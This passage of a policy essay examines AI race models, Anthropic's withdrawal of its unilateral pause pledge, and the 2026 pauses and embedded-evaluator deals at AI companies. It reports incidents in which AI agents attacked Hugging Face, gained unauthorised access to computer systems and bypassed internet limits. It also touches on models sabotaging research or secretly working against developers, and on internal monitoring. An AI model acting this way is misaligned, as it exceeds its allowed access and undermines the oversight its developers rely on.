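In one of their examples from this middle range, a firm with a small lead, exactly at the limit of what is safe, slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both stay safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the first firm has to start racing again, and its payoff is 0.3396, about 1.5 per cent less than the 0.3448 it would have received by racing from the start.

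That is a loss for the firm but not for the world, because at every date after the failed attempt, the more advanced firm is less far beyond the safe limit than it would otherwise have been. A disaster is therefore less likely by any given date. Most race models are used to work out whether restraint benefits the company that practises it. The same equations can be used to work out whether lone restraint is good for everyone, and the answer can be different.

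Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds together the hazard from each company and assumes that a catastrophe at any of them destroys what all of them stand to gain. In the model, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates the engineering of machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under a common rule that set the best pace for the three together. The probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent in the race and 4.1 per cent under the rule.

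One company's restraint achieves much less than the common rule, partly because the other companies still contribute their shares of the hazard. If each company contributes a third of the hazard, and one removed its third while the others carried on unchanged, the probability would fall only from 75 to about 60 per cent. In Gan's model, the rivals of a company that adopts the coordinated pace do slow down, but only part of the way. He adds that their response depends on how the prize is divided and need not reinforce the restraint.

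The figures are assumptions for a scenario more than findings. The starting probability of 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of the competition so that racing companies spend half their computing power on making models more capable. He then asks how much of the extra danger comes from competition for the prize and how much from each company ignoring the risk it imposes on others. Removing the competition first closes over 90 per cent of the gap between the race and the common rule. With a starting probability of 25 per cent, it closes 69 per cent of the gap, or 44 per cent when averaged over the two orders of removal.

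*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game in which each company risks only its own winnings. A company advances 1 step in each round if it chooses Safe and 1.5 if it chooses Unsafe, and the company that is further ahead at the end wins a prize of 100. Each Unsafe choice raises the chance that the company loses all its winnings. Because choosing Safe protects no one else, the game is a doubtful guide to how players would behave if one company's recklessness could ruin everyone.

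The models also seem to conflict on openness. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that hiding capabilities makes restraint harder to sustain. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety once, so they can use the information only to decide how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep watching each other and respond. If careful development is half as fast as full-speed development and B can hide its progress for six months, B can gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before A notices. A company that hopes its rival will match its restraint therefore has a reason to let outsiders see its unreleased models.

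### What a delay can buy

These comparisons all depend on how much safer a company becomes by holding back. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) argues that the case for delay depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. In his scenario, a company that put all its computing power into safety research could halve the hazard of its later models every 2.9 months. At that rate, company A would need about 7 months to reduce its risk from 10 to 2 per cent. If the research were half as productive, the company would need about 14 months.

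A may not have 14 months. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a leading developer that pauses alone to work on safety has about 12 months before its follower overtakes it, whether the whole race would have taken 18 months or 36. This result is less informative than it looks, because a 12-month catch-up time is one of the model's inputs. The AI Futures Project gives a similar estimate, which Gan uses as a deadline for the leader.

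A company that starts late can recover some of the lost time. If computing power quadruples every year, as in Gan's scenario, a company that waits a year can then follow its original schedule, a year late, with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. This leaves much more of it for safety. Growth in computing power also limits the delay from doing less research. In Gan's model of the three companies, cutting the share of computing power spent on capabilities from 50 to 25 per cent delays the end of the race only from 18 months to about 22.

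Slowing down can also add to the danger. Gan separates *state hazard*, the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world, from *step hazard*, the danger of training a more capable one. State hazard accumulates every month, so a slower company is exposed to more of it at each level, while the step hazard of reaching the same final level stays the same. Delay reduces the total only if the company learns enough about safety in the meantime. If A spent its six months of testing serving existing customers and learned nothing from the testers, its restraint could raise the risk even if B gained nothing.

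## Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once promised to do what company A is considering. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The policy included a pledge to pause if Anthropic's safeguards fell behind. Anthropic withdrew the pledge in February 2026, largely because its competitors might not pause too.

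### The pledge and its replacement

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version with the old pledge, calls the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risks acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, explains that the original policy set out levels of capability and the safeguards each level would need. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. By Anthropic's own later description, the pledge applied whether or not other developers did the same, so the company had promised to do its part of ideal restraint even if no other developer did.

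Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry list is more demanding: once AI can dramatically speed up AI research, for example, every leading developer should be able to argue convincingly that not even its own chief executive could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to these recommendations, but keeps them as a "north star" for its planning and public policy work. In Barrett's terms, Anthropic still uses the ideal as a target but declines to do its part alone.

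An appendix about competitors contains what remains of the pledge. It mainly concerns "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, its commitments depend on what it knows about its competitors.

| Anthropic's evidence about competitors | Its commitment |
|---|---|
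| Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all who have such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary |
| Strong evidence that one has a better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
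| A close competitor has weak safeguards, or nobody knows how good they are | None to delay |

The appendix leaves out the case in the last row, which is the one that matters for a lone developer.

The commitment in the first row is harder to start than to end. It starts only when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close, but ends as soon as Anthropic stops believing that its lead is significant. The policy does not define "significant". Because delay shrinks a lead, Anthropic is in effect promising to give up part of its lead for safety. If a competitor needs about 12 months to catch up, as in one of Gan's models, Anthropic would have to resume in less than a year, whether or not its safeguards were ready.

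Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. According to Anthropic, readers had found some wording unclear, so version 3.1 stated that the company remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the commitments in the table and adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases they do not cover. Anthropic regards this addition as a clarification rather than a significant change. That seems right, because a company is always free to pause and a promise to consider pausing rules out very little.

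### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic says that a *collective action problem* drove the change, meaning a problem that no single developer can solve by acting well itself. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, this "could result in a world that is less safe". In that world, Anthropic writes, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Written out as a second-best argument, the reasoning is:

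1. If Anthropic pauses, at least one competitor with weaker protections will carry on.
2. That competitor will take the lead.
3. Its lead will add more risk than Anthropic's pause removes.
4. So a lone pause will make the world less safe.
5. A company should not promise in advance to do something that will make the world less safe.
6. So Anthropic should not promise to pause alone.

Slice reasons this way when she decides not to cut because Patch isn't coming. But Slice knows where Patch is, whereas Anthropic was making a prediction. It wrote in February that the situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for, and it said only that a lone pause "could" make things worse. Those claims support a warning against promising to pause in all circumstances, but not a rule against pausing alone.

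#### Will competitors carry on?

The evidence is mixed. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and President Trump disagreed. Supporting a slowdown is much easier than slowing down, though some companies did pause work that year. GovAI notes that frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A voluntary policy can therefore shape the rules that competitors have to follow, though copying a framework is a much smaller step than copying a pause.

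The argument needs only one competitor to carry on, which is easy to believe when the competitors answer to different investors and governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warns that authoritarian powers would have AI to themselves if more careful developers did not build it. But the competitor must also be close enough to take the lead. A reckless company three years behind would not overtake Anthropic during a six-month pause.

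#### Are those competitors less careful?

Anthropic mostly asserts this. It expects to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk, but in version 3.0 it doesn't compare its safeguards with those of any named competitor. It promises to include a comparison in the *Risk Reports* it publishes every three to six months if the comparison is part of its case for going ahead.

The appendix also makes the claim harder to rely on, because Anthropic admits there that it will often lack the information to tell which of its scenarios applies. It may not know whether a competitor's safeguards are strong or weak. Yet Anthropic has no duty to match its close competitors unless it has strong evidence that all of them are careful, while the case against pausing alone assumes without evidence that somebody is careless.

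If Anthropic paused, the fastest remaining company would set the pace, and there is no reason to expect that company to have the weakest protections. It might be nearly as careful as Anthropic. By the break-even test, a pause can do harm in a race only if the likely winner is more dangerous than Anthropic would be without pausing.

#### Would the harm outweigh the good?

Anthropic starts from the claim that the overall risk depends on several developers. But that is also true when each company's risks simply add up, and in that case a lone pause makes the world safer. The argument works only if losing the lead also makes the remaining danger worse.

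How plausible this is depends on which of the policy's threats is at issue. One is that a model might help terrorists make biological weapons. If Anthropic holds back a model, terrorists have one fewer to try, and the pause does harm only if it leads people to rely on a model with weaker safeguards. Another is that an AI system used inside a company might sabotage the company's work and make a later catastrophe more likely. Pausing reduces the chance that Anthropic's own systems will do this and has no obvious effect on anyone else's. The third threat is AI that speeds up AI research. The argument is strongest for this threat, because the first company with such a system might pull far ahead of the rest, so it matters a great deal which company that is.

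The same threat makes it hard to estimate how much ground Anthropic would lose by pausing. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express gives METR's range as 1.5 to 2.8 times. If a competitor still improves at the old pace and Anthropic stops for six months, Anthropic loses six months of its lead. After resuming, it gains 0.9 months of progress on the competitor every month and makes up the loss in under seven months. If the competitor has sped up just as much, Anthropic never makes it up. METR investigated only Anthropic, so its findings don't show which case is closer to the truth.

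There is also an effect in the other direction, which the policy's argument omits. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) describes the strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and competitors adopt them to attract staff and customers. Amodei thinks this works best when Anthropic is ahead, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is therefore drawing others into two races, one towards safer practices and another towards superintelligence. If so, a pause would weaken Anthropic's good example but also relieve some of the pressure on its competitors to hurry. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

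*Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an earlier post on these policies, was more cautious. It holds that a long, enforced global pause could reduce risk significantly, but it calls the effects of a pause on large training runs in the West alone, without a pause on new computing hardware, "more ambiguous." For a pause by a single company, too, the evidence supports little more than calling the effects ambiguous, as Lipsey and Lancaster's negative corollary would lead us to expect.

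### When every company's contribution is small

Version 3.0 also allows a different argument, which Anthropic calls *marginal risk analysis*. A company argues that its own models add little danger, given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. This implies only that pausing would do little good, not that it would do harm.

Suppose three companies each sell a model that could help a terrorist build a weapon. Any one of the models would be enough, and the chance of an attack is 10 per cent. If one company withdraws its model, the chance is still 10 per cent, because the terrorist can use either of the others. Each company can therefore truthfully report that its marginal risk is zero, yet this danger would disappear if all three withdrew their models. Like the two surgeons on the golf course, none of the companies can improve the outcome alone.

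The weak point is the word "unavoidably". Each company treats the other two as fixed, although they could withdraw their models as easily as it could. This is the right way for a company to estimate the effect of its own choice if it really can't influence the others. But as an account of what the industry ought to do, it makes it seem that no company is responsible for the danger.

Anthropic has anticipated part of the problem. It promises to disclose when its models pose significant risks, even if they add little to the risk that already exists. If the industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead by arguing that it adds little to that risk, it must also publish what it knows about competitors' safeguards and what it has done to press for regulation. When this argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight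 body, must both approve. These rules make the argument more visible and harder to use casually, but a company could follow all of them and still go ahead.

### Shorter pauses and other safeguards

Even if every premise is true, the argument against a lone pause applies only to pauses long enough to lose the lead to someone worse. A company nine months ahead could still promise to stop for up to three months whenever its safeguards fell behind, whatever its competitors were doing. That promise would fall between the old pledge, which set no limit on the length of a pause, and the new policy, which requires a delay only where Anthropic has clear evidence about its lead or its competitors' precautions.

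Anthropic later tried something like this on a small scale. In November 2026, Amodei proposed that the law should make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic itself adopted a wait of 14 days, about a sixth to a quarter of what he proposed for everyone. Häggström's (2026) *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* compares the proposal to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop the car. Doing less than one's ideal share can be the best policy in a race, as the example with two companies showed. But that depends on how much safety the extra weeks would add and how much ground the developer would lose, and checking the choice of 14 days requires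 estimates of both.

The argument gives no reason to skimp on safeguards that take little time away from development. Better protection against theft, or better monitoring of AI systems inside the company, is nearly separable from what competitors do. Version 3.0 accordingly keeps many such safeguards in the company's own plan. For example, Anthropic promises to log all critical AI development work and to use AI to search the logs for signs of trouble.

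Most of the detailed targets are in a separate *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, and Anthropic describes them as public goals, not hard commitments. One goal was to develop a way of finding weaknesses in its protections against chemical and biological misuse that would do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed this goal in October 2026, nearly three months ahead of schedule. This is real progress on the safeguards, but unlike the old pledge, it doesn't establish what the company will do if its safeguards are not good enough.

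### What a conditional pledge assures

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from "binding ourselves to the mast", as Ulysses did to keep himself from steering towards the Sirens. He replied that the company was never bound so tightly. It could always revise the policy, and earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones.

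Some readers had understood the promise differently. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one quotes an earlier description of such commitments, under which developers would delay "if needed" until their safeguards were ready. The commenter thinks it would be odd to read this as having an unstated exception for when other groups weren't delaying. Another had pointed out that the same piece discusses escape clauses and expects most of the benefit to come through government policy. Still, it was at least natural to read the promise without that exception, since an Anthropic employee had defended the policies in a post called *RSPs are pauses done right*.

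Karnofsky's reply shows that the old pledge was weaker than many people thought. But to abandon it, Anthropic still had to publish a new policy and take the criticism. Version 3.0 contains an exception that lets Anthropic end a delay without revising the policy, by concluding that its lead is no longer significant.

Critics of conditional pledges object that a promise which lapses when competitors defect gives no assurance, because it lapses when people need it. For the public this is largely right, since the new policy doesn't assure them that Anthropic will never release a model whose risks it considers unacceptable.

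The objection goes too far when applied to competitors. A developer that expects Anthropic to pause regardless can take the lead without giving anything up, but under a conditional promise it gains an assurance by being careful itself. Anthropic has committed to matching the precautions of careful competitors, so they need not fear that it will undercut them. Anthropic hopes this will avoid an accidental "race to the bottom".

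Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is better at preserving restraint than at starting it, though. Suppose Slice will cut only when she has strong evidence that Patch will stitch, and Patch will stitch only when she has strong evidence that Slice will cut. Both can go golfing without breaking their word. If every AI company copied Anthropic's promise, they could all keep it without showing any restraint, because none of them would have to go first. Only the commitment that applies when Anthropic is clearly ahead can oblige it to go first.

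The promise to match also requires strong evidence about all the relevant competitors. If there are four, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four meet it is only 41 per cent. If one company is careless, Anthropic no longer has to match the three careful ones. A promise to match the most careful competitor, or a majority of competitors, would be harder to escape, but Anthropic would risk losing to the careless company.

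### Who judges the lead

Critics also worry that Anthropic has a conflict of interest. Pausing costs it money, and it decides whether its lead is significant and whether its competitors' safeguards are good enough. Its chief executive and another employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, make the final decision on each Risk Report and on any plans that depend on it.

A dispute over the policy's main threshold shows how close these judgements can be. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if, among other conditions, Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the rate it would otherwise have expected, for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. In August 2026 the company estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to the private version of the report, calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97, according to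 Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not.

On 10 November, shortly before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold after all, based on what it expected from future models. The announcement invited closer scrutiny, which is some evidence that the company will not always decide in its own commercial favour. But rapid progress also attracts investors. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, accuses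 Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable AI while telling potential investors that AI which can build itself is the company's competitive advantage. The same announcement could both warn the public and attract investors, so it reveals little about the company's motives.

Even if the threshold is met, Anthropic is obliged to delay only if it also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI has its own reasons to sound confident, but as long as its claim is credible, Anthropic can deny having clear evidence of a lead. Each company's claims of progress can therefore help release the other from a duty to wait.

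Anthropic responds to the worry about self-interest with outside review. The policy requires it for reports that cover highly capable models and leave out important information, and it bars reviewers with a financial stake in the company. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve the reviewers and can ask for further reviews. The reviewers publish their opinions but can't stop a release. They also may not be able to publish everything that matters, since Anthropic's redactions kept METR from sharing the company's forecasts for future models, which the November decision was partly based on.

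Reviewers can judge how dangerous Anthropic's models are by studying Anthropic, but even reviewers with more power would need similar access to its competitors to judge whether it has a significant lead or whether the competitors are less careful. Better rules inside Anthropic can't provide that access. Anthropic itself writes that it would probably be best for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers. Amodei has since called for legislation, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he considers self-regulation insufficient because a single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public.

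## Pauses and matched commitments at AI companies in 2026

Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause partly because it expected some competitors to carry on. About five months later, both Anthropic and OpenAI halted some of their own work. So the companies' conduct could change, but a lone developer needs to know whether its own restraint will cause a rival to hold back.

A rival can match one company's restraint, ignore it, or exploit it by speeding up or trying to win the other company's customers. To tell these apart, we need to know why the rival acted. The best evidence is usually what the companies have published, though each has an interest in looking careful.

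### The summer halts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It halted outside organisations' cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly halted its own tests. For several weeks, it also stopped using its riskier environments for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. By 31 August, the tests and most of the training had resumed.

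Anthropic looked for problems of its own because OpenAI had found some, and it paused because it found them. One company did change its conduct because of another, but it was responding to bad news rather than to restraint. A lone developer that wants to influence its rivals might therefore achieve more by publishing its incidents than by pausing quietly.

Anthropic had also held back before any of this. In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. This was partly self-interest, because a model that learns to cheat at its training tasks is both more dangerous and a worse product.

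On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, its next model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. So a rule OpenAI had written for itself slowed it down, at least for a while.

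On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company said that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It also estimated that monitoring its models used extra computing power equal to about 20 per cent of that used by the work being monitored. This extra use continues after a pause ends.

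OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. According to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it began releasing Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the warning. Fortune (2026) reports that only a handful of partners would get Astra's most advanced hacking capabilities, and that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. Some of the work on safeguards therefore also helped prepare a product for sale.

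Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes the two companies' pauses together, and they did overlap. But OpenAI described its two-week pause in the past tense, and Anthropic disclosed its own training pause after most of the training had resumed. A rival can't match or exploit a pause it doesn't know about. The main exceptions were the slowdown of Astra, public from 7 August, and the hold on OpenAI's largest run, which was public for only ten days before it ended.

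### OpenAI's second pause and its rivals' plans

In late September, OpenAI paused a much wider range of work. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company stopped training and testing its most capable models, and running them with tools, after an incident on 20 September. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

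*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) appeared days later. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, but in internal tests the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

This pause is a better test of how rivals respond, because they learned about it while it was still going on. On 30 September, Google announced a new flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, initially with restricted access (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026). Google can't have built Argon in response to a pause that had become public only days before. It might have chosen the date to take advantage of OpenAI's absence, but the timing alone is poor evidence of that. Most likely, Google ignored the pause. Even so, customers who would have bought GPT-6.1 Astra could buy Argon instead, so OpenAI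 could lose ground to a rival that had not changed its plans.

On 15 September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security. The delay counts against the assumption that rivals always carry on, but it gives little support to the hope that they will follow another developer's example, since Meta gave its own concerns as the reason.

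### Anthropic's lone commitment and OpenAI's reply

Over the summer, some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for more coordination on the speed of AI development. Anthropic distinguishes a company pacing itself, by putting safety ahead of speed in its own decisions, from pacing the whole field, which requires government and industry to coordinate in a way that outsiders can verify.

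Amodei took up the letter's theme on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argues that calls to slow down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Current models can, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
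2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed on its own only to the first step, embedded evaluators. This is sensible second-best reasoning, because the value of the evaluators is nearly separable from what rivals do. They can find faults in Anthropic's training whether or not OpenAI has evaluators too, and Anthropic can keep training while they work. The second step contains the limits on pace, which could make a lone company lose its lead. If a rival copied the first step, that would therefore be little evidence about whether it would copy a slowdown. Companies that do not slow down together may still be willing to, since Amodei says that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

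Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he called evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would have them too. This was the closest that any episode that year came to a matched commitment, because a rival made the same promise in response to the first. But OpenAI may already have been moving in this direction. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Altman as saying that pacing had been "a primary topic" of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks.

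Elon Musk, who leads SpaceXAI, also endorsed the essay but thought research itself was unlikely to slow. Companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. That would help against criminals seeking to misuse a model but would do much less about a dangerous system inside the company that built it. Anthropic itself released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after the essay.

Amodei later described one way he gets rivals to follow Anthropic. When a recruit joins because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition for staff could lead even a company that cares little about safety to match Anthropic's practices. But he is describing his own strategy, and a company can be interested in a practice without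 adopting it. thezvi adds that some candidates may praise the practice only because they want to fit in at Anthropic.

### How far the two companies kept their promises

Anthropic was the first to act, announcing a partnership with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, on 18 September in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). It admitted that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report or who should fund them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, which makes Accenture look less independent as an inspector than a non-profit organisation would.

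Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) followed on 15 October, when the company began giving METR access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may object publicly to a redaction.

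These are strong terms, and Anthropic seems to have made concessions to reach them. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. The other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons section of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. So Anthropic had largely kept its promise within five weeks, but with a single team that it chose itself.

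OpenAI took longer and has given less. On 22 September it published principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin 2026) reports that these include time for a company to fix problems before anyone publishes them. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
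|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

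OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote, quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), that METR's role is narrower than METR had proposed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

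Apollo's right to publish is limited too. It can report what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. This right protects readers somewhat, because they can at least learn where the assessors could not look.

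Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they do not meet Altman's promise. That seems right on any ordinary reading of "employee-like", since employees do not normally need permission to talk to a colleague and most stay longer than six weeks. Still, the agreements go well beyond what came before, when the three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face had six days on site.

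By December, OpenAI had partly kept Altman's promise. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, is stricter about Anthropic as well. He thinks neither company gives full employee-like access, mainly because both have intellectual property to protect.

It is also unclear how much of OpenAI's programme was a response to Anthropic. OpenAI wrote that the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that both companies signed in September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* goes further than OpenAI did and concludes that political pressure forced the company to act, while Mowshowitz writes that nobody was forcing it. California sued OpenAI over safety in the same week, but agreements with four organisations take longer than that to negotiate. The lawsuit itself therefore cannot explain them, though the expectation of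 lawsuits and regulation might.

### What the record says about matching

Few of the year's episodes count as matching.

| Restraint | What rivals did | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's halts in July and August | OpenAI paused some work too, but because of its own incident and its tests of Astra | Ignored |
| OpenAI's slowdown and pause in August | Anthropic's training pause overlapped, but followed its own incidents | Ignored |
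| Meta's delay of Muse | Other companies' pauses had separate causes | Ignored |
| OpenAI's September pause and shelved release | Google announced Argon within days | Ignored, or possibly exploited |
| Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators | OpenAI made the same promise that day and later gave narrower access | Partly matched |

Nearly all the pauses followed a problem at the company that paused. A company whose own models have just misbehaved has good reasons to stop regardless of what its rivals are doing, so these pauses are better evidence of how companies respond to their own problems than of how they respond to each other.

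Outside pressure could also have produced restraint at several companies at once. By August, US lawmakers were calling for measures to reduce the risks, including an AI Kill Switch Act, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. Financial incentives were mixed, since a reputation for care may attract some investors and customers, but so does a better model. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had filed a confidential draft for a share sale, and that Musk's company had raised $20 billion to speed up its work.

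The four unmatched pauses are weak evidence that the chance of matching is negligible. In the earlier example with two companies, a chance of 9.4 per cent was enough to make A's restraint worthwhile even when it lost a lot of ground. If each pause had that chance of being matched, and the pauses were independent, all four would still go unmatched about two times in three. It would take around 30 unmatched pauses to give strong evidence that the chance was lower. The four pauses are even weaker evidence than this calculation assumes, because rivals heard about some of them only when they were nearly over.

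The lack of clear exploitation is no more informative, because OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks, which is hardly long enough for a rival to change its plans, let alone overtake OpenAI. Company A's six months of testing would give B and C much more time to take advantage, but also more time to be persuaded. A company would provide a better test if it announced a six-month pause in advance, without an incident of its own to explain it, and let outsiders verify that it had stopped.
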